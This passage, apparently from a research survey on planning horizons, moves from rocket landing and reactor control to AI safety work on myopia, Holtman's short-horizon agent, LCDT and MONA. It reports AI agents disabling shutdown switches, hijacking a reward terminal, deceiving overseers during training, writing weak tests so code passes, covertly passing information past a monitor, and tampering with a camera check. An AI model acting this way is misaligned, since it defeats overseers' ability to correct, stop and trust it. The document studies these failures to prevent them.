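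Engine limits are another reason to plan from the end. In a landing simulated in *Optimal Bounded Thrust Powered Descent with Analytical Ground-Collision Avoidance* (2026), the thrust was at its limit for much of the descent, especially near the ground. A rocket at that limit has no spare thrust to correct a mistake, so the guidance method predicts when the thrust will reach its limit and compensates in advance. A supervisor that chose each target speed without considering the touchdown could easily correct too late.

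These plans are practical because the touchdown is close. In *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight*, Diz, Rosa and colleagues (2026) simulated landings in which the rocket calculated its path only once, at the start of the descent. A feedback controller running 50 times a second corrected departures from the path. They tested two such controllers in 500 landings each, with random winds and errors of up to 25% in the aerodynamic model. Every landing met the requirements on position, speed, tilt and rotation, although the simulations left out sloshing fuel and bending of the rocket.

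The controllers also had to handle a hazard partway down, when the effect of steering on the rocket's sideways drift reverses as the rocket slows. This happens because the force of the air on the tilted body dominates at high speed and gravity dominates at low speed. A controller that reverses its corrections at a preset speed may do so too early or too late and briefly become unstable. The designers couldn't identify this problem from the touchdown requirements, so they had to study the descent itself.

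Docking works the same way. A spacecraft must reach the port in the right position, at the right angle and at very low speed, without endangering the station. The docking controller's task ends when the latches close.

Dismantling a nuclear plant takes years, but a cleared site is still a sensible goal because clearing it is the contractor's only job and the remaining tasks form a finite list. In the retirement model discussed earlier, closure was one decision with one cost, but in practice the order of the work depends on the end state. For example, a crane needed to lift out the heavy equipment should stay up until that equipment is gone.

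The end state still does not determine how to do the work. Radiation from cobalt-60, an important source of radioactivity in old reactor steel, halves about every 5.3 years. If the contractor waits 10.6 years before cutting the steel, workers get about a quarter of the dose from cobalt-60 for the same work. Cutting now and waiting both end with a cleared site, so the plan also needs a limit on the dose or a penalty for it. A robot on the site would still get a near-term target, such as the next pipe to cut.

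### End states that must stay within reach

An end state can also matter before anyone intends to reach it. Sogokon and colleagues quote a European Train Control System requirement that an emergency brake command stay in force until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged it. Standing still is the train's fallback state and must be available throughout the journey.

The requirement that a fallback is always available differs from the requirement that the system eventually goes there. Sogokon and colleagues write the first as

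AG EF D

which means that at every point on every possible run, at least one continuation leads to D. The common logic for stating that something eventually happens, linear temporal logic, cannot express this, because it describes each run separately and has no way to refer to runs that the system could have taken instead.

Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 100 minutes and is 60 minutes from the only suitable airfield. If it continues away from the airfield for t minutes, it will have 100 − t minutes of fuel left and be 60 + t minutes away, so it must turn back within 20 minutes. The need to keep the airfield within reach limits what the aircraft can do now, even if the crew hopes to continue elsewhere.

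Requiring "at least one continuation" may still be too weak, because that continuation might depend on good weather. If a headwind could make the return take a quarter longer, the crew needs 100 − t to be at least 1.25 × (60 + t), so it must turn back within about 11 minutes. Balkan and colleagues use a stricter calculation that treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with the set of desired states and adds any state where the controller can choose a move into the set, or where every move open to the environment leads into it. Repeating this until no new states appear gives all the states from which the controller can reach a desired state whatever the environment does. Terminal sets serve a similar purpose for short plans.

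The right fallback can change within seconds. Before take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed for the runway. If an engine fails below that speed, the crew brakes to a stop. Above it, there may not be enough runway left to stop, so the crew takes off on the remaining engines and returns to land.

A reactor also needs control after it shuts down. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat, so the plant still needs cooling. This is why Cetiner and Ramuhalli's rule about removing heat covers every mode, and why plants have alternative cooling systems. A shutdown reactor still has water chemistry targets too. A supervisor that treated shutdown as the end of its task and turned off the cooling pumps could damage the core.

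An aircraft in flight can tolerate even less delay because, as Atkins and Durfee observe, it cannot "stop" and wait for a new plan. If all its engines fail, the planner has to finish while the aircraft is still high enough to glide to a landing site. For cases where there is too little time for a complete plan, they propose a temporary one that keeps the aircraft in a safe set of states while the planner works out how to reach the goal.

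Their program distinguishes states with a planned route to the goal from "deadend" states, where its plan avoids failure but does not lead to the goal. It starts replanning when the aircraft enters a dead end or a state the plan does not cover. In simulated approaches with failed landing gear or another aircraft on a collision course, the F-16 was more likely to land safely when the program detected these states than when it ignored them. The tests were fairly simple, and nothing guaranteed that the program would finish replanning in time.

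## What a distant goal gives an agent reason to do

An altitude hold cannot stop the crew from dialling in a new height. A more capable agent might be able to prevent such a change, and a distant goal might give it a reason to do so. The argument from incentives is that resources, continued operation and freedom from correction help with almost any distant goal, so an agent that plans well will tend to seek them whatever its goal is. In a leading statement of the idea, quoted in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things that improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals.

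Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward for every step it operates. Its operators will switch it off after the current step unless it disables the switch, which would reduce its total reward by 10 units. If its objective covers 5 steps, staying on is worth 4 more units, so it leaves the switch alone. If its objective covers 1,000 steps, staying on is worth 999 more units, so it disables the switch. An agent whose objective ignores everything after a certain step gains nothing from resources or freedom that it could use only after that step.

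An agent's incentive to keep operating and secure resources depends on how long outcomes count toward its objective, and a final-state goal doesn't always create that incentive. An agent whose only goal is to be switched off has no reason to resist shutdown. An agent that must decommission a power plant in 2049 has a reason to keep itself running, and its goal unchanged, until then. An agent that must keep a room at 20 °C forever has a reason to secure its electricity supply forever, even though 20 °C is an ordinary setpoint. Replacing a final state with a near-term target therefore weakens the incentive only if the objective also stops counting outcomes soon.

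### When building a capability pays

Suppose the agent can earn 1 unit a step from the start, or spend 5 steps building a new capability, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn 3 units a step. Over N steps it earns N by working and 3(N − 5) by building first. Building pays if

3(N − 5) > N

which means N > 7.5, so the horizon must be at least 8 steps. At 7 steps, building earns 6 and working earns 7. More generally, if building takes b steps and multiplies earnings by r, it pays when

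N > rb / (r − 1)

| Steps to build | Earnings per step afterwards | Shortest horizon at which building pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 56 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

A capability is worthless to an agent whose horizon ends before the capability is ready, however valuable it would be later. A horizon no longer than the building time is therefore safe, but the building time depends on how fast the agent can act. An operator who finds that an agent needs five days to build the capability might set a horizon of seven days. If the next version can build it in one day, any horizon of two days or more gives that version a reason to build it.

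A head start can also lead the agent to take on a project it would otherwise skip. With a horizon of 7 steps, the agent will not begin the five-step project. But if somebody else completes the first step, only four remain, and 3 × (7 − 4) = 9 is more than 7. An agent that replans at every step with the same horizon will then finish the project.

An agent that replans at every step can put off work indefinitely if it can improve itself in small stages. Suppose one step of building doubles its earnings, and it can build as often as it likes. With a horizon of 3 steps and current earnings of 1 per step, working throughout earns 3, while building once and then working twice earns 4. Building twice and working once also earns 4. These are the two best plans, and both begin with building, so the agent builds. At the next step it could earn 2 per step, but the same plans are still best, so it builds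 again. After ten steps it could earn 1,024 per step and has earned nothing. Every plan it made included work within three steps, but each new plan moved the work back, as happened with the controller in *LePlanner* that never quite reached its goal. A short horizon that moves forward with the agent does not limit how much capability the agent accumulates, as long as each stage would bring a net gain within the horizon.

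### Holtman's short-horizon agent

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines an agent of this type, the short time horizon agent. It acts indefinitely in what he calls the learning world, which may be the real one, and keeps a record of what it observes there. From this record it learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions. At every step, it uses the predictions to construct a planning world, which starts from the current state and ends after N steps. It looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that maximises

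E[ R(1) + γR(2) + … + γᴺ⁻¹R(N) ]

where R(k) is the reward at step k of the planning world and γ is the discount factor.

Holtman calls the planning world counterfactual because it is deliberately inaccurate. At each step, the agent plans as if the world were about to end. This is receding-horizon control with no terminal set or terminal cost. The terminal cost must be left out because an exact one would make the agent behave as if it planned forever.

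He claims three safety benefits. The agent will never develop capabilities that become useful only after more than N steps, so its overseers can more easily work out what its actions are for. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on its behaviour. And in an all-out fight with the agent, people could exploit its inability to plan far ahead.

The self-doubling agent never makes an investment that takes more than three steps to pay off, yet its capability grows a thousandfold, which anyone overseeing it would want to know. Limiting an agent to short-term investments therefore rules out little. The limit helps most when dangerous capabilities take a long time to build and yield nothing until they are complete.

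In *Graphical world models counterfactuals and machine learning*, a forum post based on the paper, Holtman calls these safety features "somewhat underwhelming" and says he finds his other mechanisms more interesting. He also notes that the agent is awkward to build with Q-learning, a common method in which an agent learns a value for each action in each state. For a short-horizon agent, the right value also depends on how many steps of the plan remain, which the usual table of values doesn't include. The simplest approach is to have the agent learn an explicit model of the world and plan with that.

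A commenter on the post raised a more basic difficulty, which is that people do not plan in equal time steps. "I will go to the store" is a single item in a plan, but it covers a large and unpredictable number of movements. Holtman replied that an agent could plan with such chunks if it learned the state each one leads to, the reward collected on the way and the time taken. An agent that could not learn the time could not enforce a horizon at all. He expects durations to be fairly easy to learn from time-stamped observations, though some plans would still run slightly past the horizon.

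A small error in an agent's estimate can be enough to change what it does. In the investment example, an agent with a horizon of seven steps will start the five-step project if it thinks the project takes four.

### Harm within the horizon and after it

A short horizon does not prevent harm that is rewarded quickly, and one of Holtman's examples takes only two steps. An agent makes paperclips, and its operators can correct its reward function through an input terminal. The agent scores each step with whatever reward function the terminal currently holds. It can make 10 paperclips now, for a reward of 10, and at most 10 more in the next step. Or it can use this step to enter a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at every later step, regardless of what happens.

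| Horizon | Making paperclips | Taking over the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | 0 |
| 2 steps | At most 20 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

With a horizon of two steps, the agent takes over the terminal. It would try even if it had only a 1% chance of overcoming the people in its way, because the expected reward would still be 10⁹⁹⁹⁸.

Holtman's remedy keeps the same horizon but has the agent score every step of a plan with the reward function that is in the terminal at the time of planning. Entering a new function then adds nothing to any plan's score and uses up a step that could have produced 10 paperclips. The agent no longer has a direct incentive to control the signal from the terminal, but it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman therefore suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a closer supply of scrap.

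He also proposes capping the reward per step, at 5,000 for instance, and fining the agent for entering a protected zone around its computer. A short horizon makes such fines easier to set. With a cap of 5,000 and a horizon of 7 steps, tampering can earn at most 35,000. If the agent has a 1% chance of being detected, a fine of 7 million lowers its expected reward by 70,000, twice the most it could gain, so it stays away. With a horizon of a million steps, the fine would have to be more than 100,000 times larger to have the same effect.

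A fine deters an agent only if it falls within the agent's planning horizon. An agent that looks 7 steps ahead has no reason to avoid a leak that begins on step 8 or a penalty that its operators impose on step 10. Holtman counts it as an advantage that wrong values about the distant future do not affect the agent, but this also means the agent ignores correct ones. Someone else has to take account of slow damage and turn it into a constraint or penalty that applies now.

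An agent's short horizon doesn't necessarily carry over to what it builds. Holtman points out that an agent that creates a second agent to help it earn reward has no reason to install its own safety mechanisms in the helper. He adds that reliably stopping such helpers in an emergency is an unsolved problem. A helper that takes one step to build could have a much longer horizon than its maker and keep working after its maker is switched off.

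### What the theorems assume about discounting

Thorstad examines two of the best-known attempts to prove that agents tend to seek power. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015), an agent moves resources among the regions of a universe for a fixed number of steps and adds up its utility over all the steps without discounting. They prove that if the agent does not care what happens in one region, and could extract resources there that would raise its total utility elsewhere, then every best strategy extracts resources from that region. Whether the resources would raise the total depends on how many steps are left. An agent with seven steps left would have no reason to extract them if doing so were like the five-step project above.

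Turner and colleagues (2021) allow any discount factor γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is best for at least as many of these reassignments as an action that keeps fewer. An agent that is switched off can only stay off, so being switched off keeps the fewest options open.

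This result holds for every γ in the range, but "at least as many" allows for a tie, and the tendency to avoid shutdown can be much stronger when the horizon is long. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall with nine rooms and then stay in any one of them. The rewards for being off, for the hall and for each room are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent with γ close to 0 gives almost all the weight to the next state, so it compares being off with being in the hall, and prefers to be off half the time. An agent with γ close to 1 compares being off with the best of the nine rooms, and prefers to be off only one time in ten.

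Turner and colleagues' remarks about real agents resisting deactivation concern agents that maximise average reward over time, without discounting. They only conjecture that agents with a discount factor γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad argues that neither model shows that AI would disempower humanity. Power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, and an agent can pursue power without doing so to the point of catastrophe. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that designers choose reward functions with some judgement, so we can infer little about their choices from a count of all possible functions.

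In his sharpest example, a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are nine rooms outside it, the best state is in Dreamland about 92% of the time, so by the counting argument most agents will go there and stay. If that is right, adding harmless states is an easy way to make agents safe. One could object that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one, but that objection depends on what agents value rather than on the number of states.

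This is a strong objection to the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. But the case for short horizons requires only that an agent with a longer horizon has more to gain from resources and continued operation, and the investment example supports that without counting reward functions. Thorstad's argument bears more on how useful a short horizon is. If designers can give agents goals and scruples that make them unlikely to seize power anyway, a short horizon removes a smaller danger, and the performance lost by ignoring the future matters more.

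### Selection over a longer period

An agent can act to improve its future results even when its designer has told it to ignore the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that those who remain are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own later inputs. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, but a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it.

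The main test described in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step. A system with a discount factor of 0, which gives later rewards no weight, should therefore never cooperate.

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a similar example in which an agent can press a button in each episode (a separate run of the task) to gain 1 unit in that episode and lose 10 in the next. Whatever the agent did last time, pressing makes the current episode 1 unit better, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should press. An agent that always presses gets 1 − 10 = −9 in every episode after the first, while an agent that never presses gets 0.

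Krueger and colleagues found that learners with a discount factor of 0 sometimes cooperated anyway. One cause was meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the agents learn. In population-based training, for example, the outer process repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones. With the button, this would spread the agents that never press, because they average 0 and the others average about −9. No agent would need to value reward from the next episode, because the outer process compares results over many episodes and the discount factor applies only to what each agent learns from its own rewards.

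Q-learning also failed the test in some runs, even without an outer process. Both methods passed when Krueger and colleagues moved the learners among several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another.

These small artificial tests show that the effect can happen, but not how often it would in a large system. They still matter for anyone who relies on near-term targets, because operators routinely keep the controllers that perform well. Suppose an airline gives each version of an autopilot a one-minute objective, and every month installs the version with the lowest fuel bill on more aircraft. The airline is then selecting for low fuel bills over a month. A version that happened to leave aircraft in a better position for the next flight would spread, and the airline might welcome that. But a version whose behaviour led crews to use it only on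 easy routes would spread too.

### Three definitions of myopia

Researchers use "myopic" for several different restrictions on an agent, and they use "time-limited" for two of them. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited" if it gives no weight to later rewards, while *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* uses the term for an agent that plans within a fixed horizon, like Holtman's. The table uses the second meaning.

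| Definition | What the agent leaves out | Main open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited | Everything after N steps | Nobody knows how to choose N, and quick harm still pays |
| Per-episode | Everything after the current episode | The agent may cooperate with its other selves, or not know which episode it is in |
| Ignoring effects on other agents | Any influence on other agents' decisions, including its own later ones | The agent cannot usefully ask for help, and somebody has to identify the agents |

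Much of this research aims to prevent deception, in which an agent behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal once developers deploy it. Such an agent gives up something now to gain more later, so an agent that ignores later gains should have no motive to deceive. The difficulty with a time limit is choosing its length. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* warns that an agent may be too incompetent to be useful if the limit is too short, and may deceive if it is too long.

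An episode gives the horizon a fixed end, which helps with the self-doubling agent. In three-step episodes, the agent would always work during at least the last step. But it would also double its earnings at least once in each episode, so its capability would still grow without limit unless the operators reset it. Resetting is much easier in a simulator than in the real world, where what an agent builds remains when the episode ends.

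*Open Problems with Myopia* describes subtler ways for later episodes to matter. An agent facing the button may reason that its earlier selves think exactly as it does, so if it refrains, they probably refrained too, and it avoids the loss of 10. It then compares 0 for refraining with −9 for pressing and leaves the button alone, although it cares only about the current episode.

An agent's uncertainty about which step it is at can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 units from every agent past step 1,000. If an agent has probability p of being past that step, it gains 1 unit by pressing and loses 10p on average, so it refrains whenever p is more than 10%. An agent that cannot tell whether it is still in training might behave well for a similar reason.

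These problems apply only to fairly sophisticated agents, since an altitude hold does not reason about its other selves. Training may also make some of them less likely. A commenter on the post expects current reinforcement learning to teach agents to defect in such dilemmas, because it rewards individual actions rather than whole policies, but still worries about agents that are unsure where they are.

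Outsiders could exploit an agent that cares only about the reward for its current action. Redwood Research (2026), in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, considers a rival nation that promises to reward an AI retroactively for helping it now. It finds it worryingly likely that reward-seeking AIs would respond to such incentives. Limiting the agent's horizon to one episode does not prevent this if the agent counts a later reward as part of the reward for its current action.

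Even an agent that ignores the future may have an unsafe goal. For instance, it could want not to press the button, and would then behave exactly like the agent that is saving up for later. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective, so knowing that an agent is myopic does not establish that it is safe. The post also distinguishes myopic training from myopic reasoning, since training an agent on immediate rewards or approval does not guarantee that it ignores what comes later.

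A myopic agent can still think about the future. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a language model predicting the next move in a chess game may have to work out how the game will continue several moves ahead. It can do this even if its only objective is the accuracy of its next prediction. Such a model has a long planning horizon and a very short objective horizon, the opposite of the controllers with exact terminal costs.

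*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* restricts the influence its agent considers, without setting a time limit. The agent decides using a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. Before choosing, it cuts the last link on every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, and it treats its own later decisions as those of another agent. It replaces each cut link with a fixed expectation of what the other agent will do.

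The post tests this on an agent that passes through several training stages and then several stages of real use, without knowing which stage it is in. The agent earns 1 unit if it defects in training, where an overseer then stops it, and 4 if it waits until real use. An ordinary agent may do best by cooperating for a while. The LCDT agent assumes nothing it does can affect the overseer, so it sees no point in waiting and defects at once, while developers can still catch it.

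The same assumption makes the agent useless for many jobs. It would not ask a person to open a door, because it believes that asking cannot change what the person does. If its reward depends on a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its actions. Its designers must also make sure that its model labels people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of moving parts, LCDT cuts no link and the agent is free to deceive. In a comment on the post, Holtman considers LCDT and time limits equally useful but imperfect ways of suppressing deception.

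LCDT also permits some very long plans, provided they do not depend on influencing anyone. In the post's example, an agent starts building a paperclip factory. It cannot plan to persuade its later self to finish the factory, but if it already expects its later self to keep building, it has a reason to lay the foundations today.

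## Experiments with learning agents on near and distant objectives

Most of the agents in the incentive argument so far were hypothetical. Researchers have also trained real agents over longer and shorter horizons, some to find out whether a short horizon prevents misbehaviour and others to find out whether it makes agents better at their tasks.

### Training on one step at a time

The most detailed safety experiments come from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They call it multi-step if it needs at least two steps that pay off only in combination, such as weakening a check and then taking advantage of the weakness. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because at each step k it trains the agent to maximise

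r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(n)

A step that earns nothing now therefore gets credit for the reward it makes possible later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only

r(k) + a(k)

Here r(k) is the immediate reward and a(k) is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn actions that help much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happened after the step.

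The approval plays the same role as the terminal cost in receding-horizon control. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if a(k) is the exact value of the best continuation, an agent trained this way acts optimally over the whole task, which is Bellman's principle again. The safety benefit depends on the approval reflecting only what the overseer expects to work, whereas a learned terminal cost can reflect any strategy that happened to score well. They also show that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

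### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first two tests, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and each task had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards at the same steps and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first.

In the programming test, the model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the checks were correct, but not on how thorough they were, and the second depended on how many checks the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write checks so easy that wrong programs passed. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good checks. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had to instruct the model to program badly at the start because it was already too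 good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected the learning in subtle ways.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

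The MONA model scored about that much. The ordinary model scored higher, yet the monitor almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to pass nationality on in a form the monitor missed. It may not have learned this to evade the monitor, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality and the model still passed the information on covertly.

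The third test, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a grid of 16 squares. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by interfering with the camera and pushing in a second box. If this takes ten extra steps, the agent loses 0.10 and earns 1, which is worthwhile if it counts rewards over the whole run. If its horizon ends before the second box goes in, it counts only the step penalties.

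The researchers first calculated the agent's behaviour, without training a neural network, for horizons from 1 step to the full 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the job as intended, and tampering became more common as the horizon grew. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but some horizons still gave good performance without tampering. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the job at all.

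The researchers also made the camera harder to block, so that the agent needed two or three boxes. Tampering then appeared only at longer horizons. This fits the earlier investment example, where a horizon is safe if it ends before a new capability is ready. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers will not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

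### Who supplies the foresight

The benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan test, the researchers scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the model learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality. In the extreme case, an overseer who plays out the whole task and approves each step according to the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

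In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers to predict whether a step belonged to intended behaviour or to tampering, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Runs with tampering | Runs with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
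| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows give results for neural networks that Farquhar and colleagues trained. Heath took these figures from their published data without repeating the training, so they are not an independent replication. The agent in the third row trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the others, and Heath ran most of his settings only once. As he says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper, so the third row does not show whether learned approval would stay safe in an agent that had learned to do the job.

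### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks and some from good strategies that no overseer foresaw. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought at first that the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

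MONA also does not prevent a harmful action that earns reward in a single step. In the programming test, for instance, the model could still write a program that recognised the checks and returned the expected answers. Multi-step hacks remain possible too, because an agent may take the first step of one for some other reason and then find that the next step is rewarded.

An agent can also earn less by looking further ahead. In a three-step example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A fourth test, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion the researchers expected MONA to prevent. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it.

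### Shorter horizons and performance

In robotics, shortening the horizon can greatly improve performance. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on fixed records of past behaviour, with up to a billion steps per task. The tasks were arranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and walking a humanoid through a maze. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Using a network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but was not enough to solve them all.

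The researchers blame the way most of these methods learn the value of a state. The methods base it on their own estimate for the next state, so any error in that estimate spreads backwards. The researchers tested this on a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states, where the agent must choose the right one of two actions in every state and goes back to the start after a mistake. In the longest lock, the first estimate is about 4,096 links from the end if each estimate depends on the next state, but only about 64 links away if each depends on the state 64 steps ahead. The 64-step version had much smaller errors, and its success rate fell more slowly as the lock got longer.

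Dividing the controller in two also helped. An upper part chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a lower part chooses the actions to reach it. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, uses both ideas. The table gives success rates after one million of the five million training steps.

| Task | Recorded steps | Best standard method | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 20% |
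| 20-button puzzle | 1 million | 15% | 0% |
| 20-button puzzle | 10 million | 19% | 77% |
| 20-button puzzle | 100 million | 20% | 91% |

With the smallest dataset, SHARSA did worse than two of the four standard methods and no better than the other two. Its 20% success rate on the cube task came almost entirely from one of the five arrangements tested. A simpler method that used subgoals but only imitated the recorded behaviour also reached 20%, so the subgoals seem to account for the improvement on this task. By the end of training, only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered all of them. The robots also received exact positions instead of camera images, which made the conditions favourable.

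SHARSA's upper part always receives the final goal. These results therefore support giving a lower-level controller near-term targets on the way to a distant goal, as in the road network example, but not removing the distant goal.

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct cases where learning from short segments must fail. Suppose an agent can take 1 unit or nothing at each of ten steps, and taking anything leads to a single loss of 100 right after the tenth step. A learner that counts only the ten steps prefers taking a unit every time, which scores 10, to taking nothing, which scores 0. With the loss included, taking the units totals −90, which is worse than taking nothing.

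In another of their cases, the first action decides the outcome, but every segment the learner sees starts after that action and ends before the outcome. The learner could not work out which action was better, however much data it had. These mathematical examples do not show how often real tasks have this structure. Park and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of SHARSA, which assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible within each short segment.

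### Intermediate rewards for language-model agents

A reward given only at the end of a long task does not show which of a language-model agent's actions mattered. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, developers are moving toward feedback on individual steps as tasks get longer. In *HINT-SD*, however, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave feedback only on the actions that seemed to have caused a failure. On two benchmarks where agents complete tasks by using software tools, this beat feedback on every turn by up to 13.6 percentage points on average, and each training step took less than half as long.

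*LexiHorizon* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward for agents that search for information. It adds a limited bonus for using search tools, but only in runs whose final answer earned some reward. An agent therefore cannot collect the bonus by searching endlessly without finding a useful answer.

An agent rewarded for intermediate steps can still have a long-term objective. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary models also received a reward at each step, but they learned multi-step hacks because the training added up the rewards from all the steps.

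Other experiments change how long a run may last. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that letting agents interact with their environment more times in each training run improved their success until it plateaued. Their method sets the limit on interactions by tracking the length that 90% of successful runs stay within.

Long training runs can do harm beyond some point. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that one agent solved a text-editor task in five of eight attempts, while an agent trained with twice the horizon solved it in three of eight and took nearly twice as many turns. That gap could be chance, but failed runs on another task suggest a reason. The agent often had a working solution, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting fault. The same persistence helped on tasks where the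 agent had to recover from mistakes.

Longer tasks are also generally harder. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), the share of hidden rules that agents discovered by experiment fell sharply as the number of rules rose from one to five. But more rules also give the agent more to work out, so the result does not isolate the effect of length.

### Whether longer goals make agents harder to stop

If the argument from incentives is right, an agent with a more distant goal will do more to gain resources and avoid interruption. No published experiment appears to have tested this by varying how far ahead an AI agent's goal extends and measuring either behaviour. Camera Dropbox comes closest. In it, a longer horizon led to more tampering with a monitor, but the agent was a calculation on a 16-square grid.

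*CEO-Bench* (2026) varied the time horizon of a stated goal by asking language-model agents to maximise a simulated company's cash over 50 days instead of 500. No model ended the 50 days with more cash than it started with. The comparison measured business results, but not whether the agents sought extra resources or resisted interruption.

Other work deals with shutdown but not with how far ahead the agent's goal lies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the run last longer. The training rewards an agent for making each available run length equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as it can in whichever length occurs. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs has nothing to gain by delaying shutdown. Cullen and colleagues consider the method promising, but it changes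 the agent's preference about run length, while the goal of collecting coins stays the same.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which is about shutdown tests, cites *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. However, a task can be incomplete whether it is due in an hour or a year. A direct test of whether the deadline matters would give the same model the same job and the same chance to block a shutdown, and change only the deadline.

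### What each experiment varied

"Horizon" has several meanings in this research. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists measures such as the number of actions, the amount of text, the time taken and the number of changes made outside the agent. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, which were what mattered. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The experiments above also differed in which part of the system they changed.

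| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| MONA with language models | Training horizon: whether later reward counted toward earlier steps | The instructions and the rewards |
| MONA calculations in Camera Dropbox | Planning horizon: how many steps ahead the agent looked | The grid and the reward for each box |
| Park and colleagues | Training horizon, and in some methods the use of subgoals | The final goal |
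| Zhang and colleagues | The number of interactions allowed in a training run | The kinds of task |
| *CEO-Bench* | Stated goal: cash after 50 days or 500, with the simulation shortened to match | The instruction to maximise cash |

An operator who tells a trained agent to "hold this level until tonight" changes only the stated goal. The agent's training may have rewarded it for results over much longer periods, and it may still plan well past tonight. The MONA experiments changed the training but not the instructions, so they do not show how such an agent would respond to a nearer target.

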